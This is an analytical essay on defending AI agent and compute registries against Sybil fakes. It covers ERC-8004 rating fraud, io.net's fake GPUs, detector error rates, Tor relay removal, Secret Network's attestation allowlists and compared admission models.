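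Other counts of the same registry support the general picture. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) found that only 67 of the first 10,000 entries on Ethereum listed a service and that ten wallets owned 51% of the 10,000. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 386,665 entries on 26 blockchains as of 3 August 2026. Its figure for Base, 40,591, is lower than the figure from the May study, so that study and this one evidently count differently, and comparing their totals would not be a sound way to measure growth.

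### What a shared funder proves

ERC-8004 doesn't let owners rate their own agents, but an owner can get around this by using a new wallet. One top rating can lift the median agent's average above 90 out of 100. On Base this costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent among those with traceable payments had received $0.70.

To find such wallets, Xiong and colleagues used the fact that a new wallet needs some cryptocurrency to pay its first transaction fee. They traced the first payment into each reviewer's wallet back to its source and flagged reviewers with the same source.

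A shared first funder suggests that two reviewers have the same owner, but the evidence is weaker if many unrelated reviewers also used that funder. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 pairs of reviewers have a common owner, and that 80 of those 100 share a first funder. If the funder is an obscure private wallet, perhaps 10 of the 9,900 unrelated pairs also share it, so 89% of the pairs that share it have a common owner. If the funder is a popular exchange from which 40% of unrelated pairs withdrew their first coins, 3,960 unrelated pairs share it, and only 2% of the pairs that share it have a common owner. The researchers excluded smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) as funders, but they describe no such exclusion for exchanges' wallets.

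Their own data give another reason for caution. On Base, 770 ratings cited a payment, and flagged reviewers wrote 713 of them. The researchers traced 669 of the cited payments to real transactions, so at least 612 of the flagged ratings cited real payments. Those reviewers may have paid an accomplice or copied someone else's transaction number, but some may be ordinary customers.

Behaviour is better evidence. In one group on Base, 80 wallets funded through the same contract each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them then did nothing more. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for this. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the chain's total, and gave a score of 70 in 73% of them. The flagging rule ignores contracts as funders, so it could have missed the Base group, and it could also have flagged honest customers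 of an exchange. Those it flagged are therefore reasonable suspects, but the percentages in the table shouldn't be read as a count of fakes.

### Testing the suspects

A test can settle some cases without establishing who owns which entries. The Sybilhunter team also fetched websites' certificates through each of Tor's exit relays, which pass users' traffic on to the public internet, and compared them with the correct ones. A wrong certificate meant that someone was intercepting the traffic. With this and similar tests, the team found 251 malicious exit relays in about 18 months. But the relay's internet provider might sometimes have been responsible, so failing a test didn't always show that the relay's operator was at fault.

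An AI registry can give all suspected providers a hardware challenge at the same moment, and send suspected evaluators a chatbot with planted faults. It should use tests that a fake can't easily learn to pass. The marketplace io.net struggled to do this in April 2024. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* reports that its chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, said about 1.8 million fake graphics processors had tried to connect in the hope of collecting rewards. He described the days that followed as a game of cat and mouse.

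Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports that io.net's network had recently appeared to have more than half a million nodes. After running tests, io.net announced 120,000 "verified" nodes, but fakes had passed those tests too. The final count was about 12,000. If all of these were among the 120,000, about nine out of ten verified nodes were fake.

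The clean-up also cut off genuine suppliers. Shadid said supply might be lower for a while as partners rejoined, so the 12,000 may leave out real processors that had not yet reconnected. The published figures don't show how many were left out, because they count different things: attempted connections, listed nodes and processors that customers could use.

### How many mistakes a good detector makes

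Suppose a detector catches 99% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of genuine entries, and the operator removes everything it flags. In the invented registry of 200 genuine providers and 1,800 fakes, the operator removes 1,782 fakes and 4 genuine providers, leaving 18 fakes among 214 entries. A customer who then picks an entry at random has an 8.4% chance of choosing a fake, down from 90%.

The same detector gives very different results when the number of fakes changes.

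| Fakes among 200 genuine providers | Fakes left | Share of remaining list that is fake | Genuine share of removed entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.05% | 29% |
| 200 | 2 | 1% | 2% |
| 1,800 | 18 | 8.4% | 0.2% |
| 18,000 | 180 | 48% | 0.02% |

During a flood of fake registrations, nearly every entry this detector flags is fake, but many fakes remain in the registry. At io.net's scale, with 1.8 million fakes and 12,000 genuine processors, it would leave about three fakes for every two genuine processors. In quiet times few fakes remain, but more than a quarter of the removed entries are honest. An operator should therefore not let software remove entries automatically when there is no sign of an attack.

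Reviewers can reduce both kinds of mistake, but where they spend their time matters. Checking all 1,786 removed entries at two hours each would take one person about two years and find four genuine providers. Checking the 214 remaining entries would take less than three months. If the reviewers recognised 12 of the 18 fakes among them, the fake share would fall to 3%. They may recognise fewer, because the fakes that got past the detector look the most like genuine providers.

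The operator also has to estimate the detector's error rates, which is difficult. It could run the detector on 50 providers that its staff have visited. Even if the detector flagged none of them, its false alarm rate might still be 5%, because a detector with that rate would flag none of 50 real providers about 8% of the time. The catch rate is even less certain, because the operator can measure it only on fakes it knows about. This rate will also fall as attackers learn which traits to vary.

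### Removing an entry and hearing the appeal

Tor Project staff try to work with a relay's operator to fix a problem before they propose removing the relay, unless its behaviour is plainly malicious. They can only recommend removal, which a majority of the directory authorities must approve, so no single employee can remove a competitor's relay or be bribed to do so.

The operator can give notice before removing an entry for a harmless fault. The message *these ~790 tor relays will be removed from the network* (2019) listed relays with outdated software a week before their removal, and owners could keep their relays in the network by upgrading. But if a thief holds Tern Compute's key, the operator should suspend the entry at once, without notice, and investigate afterwards.

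The public also needs to know why the operator removed an entry. When Tor was removing the 57 relays in 2017, nusenu asked the project to publish the reason, the time, what it had blocked and for how long, and whether anyone had contacted the operator. For the companies that Larch Assurance's owner set up, a notice might read: "On 12 October 2026 the operator removed 19 evaluators because they had falsely declared that they had different owners. The operator asked them for an explanation on 21 September and received none. They may appeal until 11 November." This notice cites a statement by the evaluators that somebody can check. If the reason were only "suspicious activity", an honest company would not know what to rebut.

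A notice that explains exactly how the operator found the fakes would help the next attacker. gk says Tor has to balance openness against this risk. A registry can publish the rule that an entry broke and keep the detection threshold secret, but the accused party should see the evidence against it. Otherwise, a party flagged for sharing a first funder with other entries could not explain that the funder is a popular exchange with thousands of customers.

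Someone who took no part in the removal should hear the appeal. The four genuine providers can usually prove they are real with a call to a director or a visit. If they succeed, the operator should restore their original admission dates so they don't have to repeat probation.

Attackers can also flood the appeals process. If all 1,782 removed fakes appealed, the hearings would take another two years, and a reviewer who wrongly accepted 5% of the appeals would let 89 fakes back in. The operator can instead hold one hearing for each group of linked entries, with a separate hearing only for a member that offers evidence it doesn't belong to the group. A small fee, refunded if the appeal succeeds, would discourage the remaining fake appeals.

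### Telling users and revisiting old decisions

The hospital's software detects a revocation when it next downloads the operator's list of withdrawn keys. If it downloads the list only when a job starts, it could keep sending records to a removed provider for weeks. It should download the list again before each new batch of records and stop if the provider's key is on it. In urgent cases the operator should also call the relying parties and warn any other registry that has copied the entry.

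The withdrawal must record both when the operator made the decision and when the entry stopped being trustworthy. Suppose a thief stole Tern's key on 3 June and the operator withdrew it on 10 June. The hospital can still rely on work that Tern did in May, but it has to treat any records sent between those dates as possibly the thief's. If Tern had lied about its data centre from the start, every job since its admission would be in doubt, but if it had gone out of business, its old work would be as trustworthy as before.

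The hospital can sort its old jobs in this way only if it kept records of them. For each job, its software should save the list's version number and the fingerprint of the entry it relied on. After a revocation, the hospital could use these records to identify which patients to warn.

Some panel verdicts still stand after a fake evaluator is removed. If three evaluators voted unanimously and one was fake, the two genuine votes are still a majority. If the vote was two to one and the fake was on the winning side, the genuine votes are tied and the registry has to draw a new panel. It should also tell the developer about the fake, which may have copied the model.

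Ratings by fake customers can affect far more decisions. When Xiong and colleagues deleted the ratings by flagged reviewers, 16% of the rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base had none left. Among agents that kept some ratings, the median change was a fall of 11 points on Ethereum and a rise of 9 on BNB Smart Chain, where the flagged ratings had been lower than the rest. A registry should show an agent with no ratings left as unrated instead of keeping its old score. It should also archive the deleted ratings, as ERC-8004 does when a reviewer withdraws one, so that a buyer can look up the score on the day they relied on it.

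## Choosing how open registration should be

Strict admission leaves the operator with fewer fake registrations to find and remove later. But it also turns away honest applicants, and it gives somebody the power to choose which ones.

### Four models

With open registration, anyone who fills in the form gets an entry, perhaps after paying a fee. The ERC-8004 agent registries work this way. With endorsed registration, software admits anyone who presents a valid endorsement from a party the operator accepts, such as a data centre company. With approval, staff or voters examine each applicant, as the reviewer did with Tern Compute. In a members-only registry, existing members decide who joins.

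Microsoft's *Common Governance Operations* describes software for networks that several organisations run together, in which a new machine stays "pending" until the members vote to trust it. monetd, a program for running a blockchain, is stricter. An existing member has to nominate the newcomer and every member has to vote yes, so a single member can keep out a competitor.

| Model | Fakes admitted | Delay | Cost to a small applicant | Privacy | Who can exclude an honest applicant |
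|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | As many as an attacker will pay for | Minutes | A fee at most | A pseudonym is enough | Nobody, unless the fee is too high |
| Endorsed | Those that get past the most careless endorser | Minutes, once the applicant has an endorsement | The endorser's price, or a move to a data centre that gives endorsements | The endorser knows who the applicant is, but the operator may not | The endorsers, and whoever chooses them |
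| Approved | Those that fool the reviewers | Days or weeks | Paperwork, staff time and perhaps a deposit | The operator keeps the documents | The operator or the voters |
| Members only | Few, unless members collude | Until the members vote | Getting to know the members | The members know who the applicant is | Competitors who joined earlier |

Endorsements of a machine's location don't limit how many entries one party can hold. An attacker could rent 100 machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud and obtain 100 valid entries, so a registry that counts entries would need a separate check on owners.

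### The arguments for openness and for checks

The best argument for open registration is that when software admits everybody, nobody can sell or abuse the power to decide who gets in. Someone can bribe or threaten an employee who decides on applications, and a government can order that employee to reject a critic. Established companies also profit when entry is difficult, so if 20 listed evaluators vote on newcomers, each has a financial reason to reject a 21st who charges less.

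The best argument for checks is that they let a stranger rely on an entry. A hospital that has never heard of Tern Compute can consider hiring it if the registry has confirmed who Tern is and where its machines are. This helps newcomers as well as customers. In a list where most entries are useless, as in the ERC-8004 registries, a sensible customer will pick a name they already know, so an honest newcomer that registered in a minute can still wait a year for its first job.

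How open registration should be depends on how much harm one bad entry can do. Extra providers help a customer who compares their answers. But *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that when all providers hold the same secret, each additional one puts that secret at greater risk.

### Secret Network and the attacks of 2025

Secret Network, a blockchain that runs programs on encrypted data, stores such a secret on its protected machines. The secret, called the consensus seed, is a master key that can decrypt the network's private transactions. If there were 200 machines and each had an independent 0.1% chance of belonging to an attacker, the chance that at least one did would be 18%.

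Secret Network had one security scare before 2025. SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes hardware flaws, disclosed in August 2022, that could have exposed the seed and with it every private transaction since the current chain began. The network froze registration that October, but nobody could determine whether an attacker had already used the flaws.

By September 2025 the network was again open to any machine with a valid attestation. The WireTap researchers used a forged attestation to join its test network and received the test network's seed. They recommended that such networks stop letting arbitrary parties join as trusted machines.

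According to the June 2026 review, every network that published a response to the attacks either already controlled admission or added controls afterwards. Secret Network's own statements support this. On the day of the disclosure, it announced that a recent upgrade had suspended the admission of new machines, limited the network to a list of trusted ones and replaced the seed. The evidence for the other networks is thinner, because the review has only one table row for those that researchers attacked directly, with the entry "migrated or added allowlists". The review also doesn't count networks that published nothing. The reviewer works for Ritual, which depends on the same hardware and has little to gain from such an unflattering conclusion.

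Secret Network soon relaxed its ban. *Upcoming Network Upgrades*, a notice to machine operators, announced a new rule for November 2025. Azure machines could join automatically, because Microsoft's signature showed that they were in its data centres. Any other machine needed approval from either holders of the network's currency, SCRT, or the developer, SCRT Labs. The holders could approve a machine by vote, and SCRT Labs could add it to the list in the next upgrade. Secret Network (2026) also planned to admit machines with Intel's ownership endorsements without restriction. According to *Mainnet Upgrade to 1.25*, a later version added support for machines that the Proof of Cloud Alliance had checked.

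The automatic route has since closed. Secret Network's *Allowlist and machine replacement*, updated for version 1.27.2, states that every machine needs approval, "including Azure", and mentions no exemption for other endorsements. Version 1.27.2 followed version 1.26, which *Upcoming Secret Network 1.26 Upgrade* scheduled for 18 August 2026. The instructions give no reason for the change. According to *$SCRT is Moving to Arbitrum*, SCRT Labs had announced that it would end its support on 1 September, but it is unclear whether its departure had anything to do with the new rule. The June review had cited the Azure route as an early step back towards openness.

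### Admission by vote

Someone who wants to add a machine to Secret Network now has to do the following.

1. They run a program that prints the machine's identifier, which is derived from its PPID.
2. They submit a proposal with this identifier and the name by which the community knows them, which may be an alias. The deposit is 5,000 SCRT.
3. Holders of SCRT vote for seven days. A deposit of 12,500 SCRT shortens this to one day but raises the required majority from a half to two-thirds.
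4. If the proposal passes, the applicant sends a second transaction that adds the machine to the list.

The deposit of 5,000 SCRT is small. It was worth about $166, based on a comment in the discussion under *Secret^3*, a 2026 plan for new management of the network. The comment put the total value of all SCRT at about $12 million, and 362 million tokens existed before the plan.

The vote is a greater obstacle. In *Adding New Machine for Zonescan / Cosmonaut Stakes*, Dan had run a machine on the network for a year or two and maintained its main public search tool. He still needed a one-day vote to add one server before an upgrade that would otherwise have taken the tool offline. His name probably reassured the voters. A stranger's proposal would give them only an unfamiliar name and a 40-character string, because the standard form doesn't ask for evidence of where the machine is.

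Large holders of SCRT have considerable power over these votes. At least 33.4% of the voting tokens must take part, and a proposal fails if more than 33.4% of the votes cast are vetoes. If 40% of tokens take part, holders of 13.4% of all tokens can veto an applicant. *Secret^3* warns that large holders can delay or defeat proposals and says they have done so before. *Community Continuance of Secret Network (L1)* names SCRT Labs as a large holder that has blocked proposals. Neither gives an example of a rejected machine, but admissions are decided with the same tokens.

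The rule also has a gap, because operators can replace their listed machines without a vote. The software checks that the old machine belonged to the same key and that the new one isn't already listed, but the instructions don't mention a location check. An operator could win approval for a machine in a guarded data centre and later replace it with one in a garage. The voters are in effect approving the operator, so an AI registry that certifies locations should treat every replacement as a new application.

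### Handing admission to large companies

Critics of the Azure route objected to giving a few large companies control over who could join. On the day of the disclosure, Secret Network said that only Microsoft, Google and IBM offered services that could guarantee a machine's location. In June 2025, Intel had made its own checking service free for customers of the same three clouds, and it offered no support to anyone else. In a comment on the June review, one reader asked whether its advice amounted to trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

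The reviewer replied that the 2025 attacks require physical access to a machine, which an ordinary attacker can't get in those companies' buildings, but conceded that governments remain a threat. According to the review, the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters (secret demands for records) in 2023.

Another reader argued that every network needs some filter against Sybil attacks, and that careful members could make a network less concentrated by choosing whom to admit. Internet Computer's *Adding Additional Node Machines to an Existing Allowance* (2026) contains a rule with this aim, under which an existing provider can add machines only if they make the network more decentralised. The same test applies to new providers. This could favour a small company in a country with few machines over a large company that already has many, but someone would still have the power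 to judge what counts as decentralised.

The objection to the Azure route is sound, but the present vote just shifts the power to large holders of SCRT. It would be better to accept more kinds of endorser, including smaller data centre companies and independent witnesses. iExec promotes the Proof of Cloud Alliance as an alternative to an "Elite Club" of technology giants. But the alliance's members would also control who can register, sometimes including their own competitors.

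### Google's plan for Android developers

A dispute over Android apps shows why it matters what happens to people who don't register. In August 2025 Google announced that certified Android phones would install apps only from developers who had verified their identity with Google, including apps from outside Google's store. Google planned to start in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and extend the rule to other countries from 2027.

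Google said it had found more than 50 times as much malware in apps from the wider internet as in its own store. It compared verifying developers to an airport identity check, which is separate from the bag search. Verification would make it harder for a developer Google had banned under one name to return under another.

F-Droid, a volunteer project that distributes free, open-source apps, replied in September 2025 that the plan would end the project in its existing form. It couldn't force independent developers to register, and if it registered their apps itself, it would in effect take over their right to distribute them. F-Droid also argued that its own method gives users better evidence about an app, because it builds the app from published source code that anyone can inspect to see what the app does.

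Google later made concessions. It announced a way for experienced users to install unverified apps, with warnings and a one-day wait meant to stop scammers who rush their victims. It also planned free accounts that would let students and hobbyists share apps with a small number of devices.

The two sides disagree more about who may require an identity check than about its value. When phones block unregistered apps, the developers of those apps lose access to most users. By contrast, Secret Network's *Registering SGX Provider with the Contract* describes an optional public list of machines that offer a service to others. An unlisted provider can still serve anyone who knows its address.

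An AI registry should make entry easier if registration is compulsory. For example, once California's auditor registry becomes compulsory in 2029, a wrongly rejected auditor would lose all the work that requires registration. The state therefore has good reason to keep registration simple and to keep any mark of competence separate.

### Certificate logs

The public logs of website certificates combine open submission with endorsement. Under the 2013 standard for Certificate Transparency, anyone may submit a certificate to a log, but the log must reject it unless the certificate's chain of signatures leads to an authority on the log's published list.

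The log's operator doesn't need to know who submitted the certificate. The rule prevents people from filling the log with millions of certificates they made themselves, and ensures that each entry identifies the authority responsible for it. The authority's limits on how many certificates it issues then protect the log from mass submissions.

The rule doesn't exclude false certificates. A log would have accepted the false Google certificate from DigiNotar, because browsers still trusted DigiNotar at the time. This is intentional, since the domain's real owner can find a false certificate only if it is in the log. An AI registry could use the same rule for a public record of endorsements, but it shouldn't present that record to customers as a list of trustworthy providers.

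### Designs that ease the conflict

The simplest compromise is to list everyone and show endorsements separately. Tern's entry might state that the registry operator has confirmed Tern's domain, that a data centre company has endorsed twelve of its machines and that nobody has tested their speed. A customer's software can hide entries that lack the endorsements the customer needs. But most people never change default settings, so whoever chooses the default filter has nearly as much power as someone who approves applicants. The operator should publish the default filter and let users replace it.

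Several competing endorsers can reduce both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections. Suppose each of five endorsers wrongly approves 2% of fakes and wrongly rejects 10% of honest applicants, independently of the others.

| Endorsements required | Chance that a fake gets in | Chance that an honest applicant doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1, from the only endorser | 2% | 10% |
| 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 0.001% |
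| 2 of 5 | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | Almost zero | 41% |

If any one of five endorsements is enough, the registry admits almost five times as many fakes as it would with a single endorser, because an attacker has to fool only one of the five. Requiring two of the five admits fewer fakes and rejects fewer genuine applicants than relying on a single endorser. The benefit shrinks if all five endorsers rely on the same company record. Applying to each additional endorser also takes a small provider time and money.

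Some honest applicants need to hide their names. A researcher who tests a state-owned company's AI system might be arrested for publishing the results. The operator, or an institution it trusts, can check the researcher's identity, keep it on file and list them as "Evaluator 17". The researcher can build a reputation under that name, and the operator can still prevent one person from registering 20 times. A thief or a court could obtain the file, but the operator can reduce this risk by encrypting it so that opening it requires two of three custodians in different countries. Customers can't investigate a pseudonymous evaluator's ties to a developer, so the operator has to do it.

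Applicants also need protection from an operator that ignores its own rules. In *Trust Without Trusting*, Kroehl (2026) warns that whoever sets the rules for a closed marketplace or consortium can apply them in private. Kroehl, whose company runs a trust service for AI agents, proposes publishing enough data for outsiders to check, by redoing the computation, whether the operator followed the rules. His protocol sets five conditions on the parties that rely on the system, including a minimum number of parties, their independence and a cap on any one party's voting weight. These conditions make it harder for a few insiders to pose as a broad consensus, but meeting them wouldn't by itself show that an operator was right to reject a particular applicant.

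The operator could record every application in a transparency log, with the version of the rules, the result of each check and the decision. If the operator rejected Tern even though it had a valid endorsement and had paid its deposit, anyone could see that the operator had broken its own rules. This works for rules that software can apply, but it is less useful for judgments, such as rejecting Larch Assurance because its test methods seemed weak. Those are a matter for the appeal.

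The operator can also combine the four models in one registry, with stricter requirements for roles that could do more harm. For example, anyone could get a basic entry, but working on confidential data would require an endorsement, and sitting on an audit panel would require approval. Customers would then have to know which tier they need.

### Three users

Suppose a student wants to rent a graphics processor for ten hours to train a small model on public data. Providers in an open registry charge $0.50 an hour, and endorsed providers charge $0.80. The student pays by the hour and leaves a provider after one hour if it doesn't work. If half of the entries in the open registry are fake, the student pays for one wasted hour on average, for a total of $5.50, compared with $8 for an endorsed provider. Not counting the student's time, the open registry stays cheaper until about 86% of its entries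 are fake. The student should still repeat a small part of the job elsewhere to check the result, and shouldn't send passwords or private files.

A company that wants to run its AI model on somebody else's processors has to send the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. A provider that copied the weights could run the model or sell it, and the company couldn't make them secret again. If the weights were worth $50 million, a 0.1% risk of theft would be an expected loss of $50,000, so a $5,000 visit to the provider that halved the risk would be worth the money.

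Such a company should choose one or two approved providers and require two unrelated parties to endorse the location of their machines. Its software should send the weights only to those machines, after checking their attestations. The number of other providers in the registry then doesn't affect the company's security. The company also has to consider which government could give orders to the provider, since that government could also give orders to an endorser in the same country.

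A regulator that accepts an audit of a medical chatbot decides for patients who have no say in which evaluator does the work. It should therefore approve evaluators individually, against published criteria and with a right of appeal. It can ask established evaluators for technical advice, but it shouldn't let them vote on their future competitors. A new evaluator could start on probation, auditing only lower-risk systems.

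The regulator can still take information from anyone. Suppose an employee of the developer discovers that the chatbot reveals patients' details when a question mentions a certain drug, and reports this under a pseudonym. The regulator shouldn't count the report as an audit, but it can check the claim by asking the chatbot a question that mentions the drug, without knowing who sent the report.
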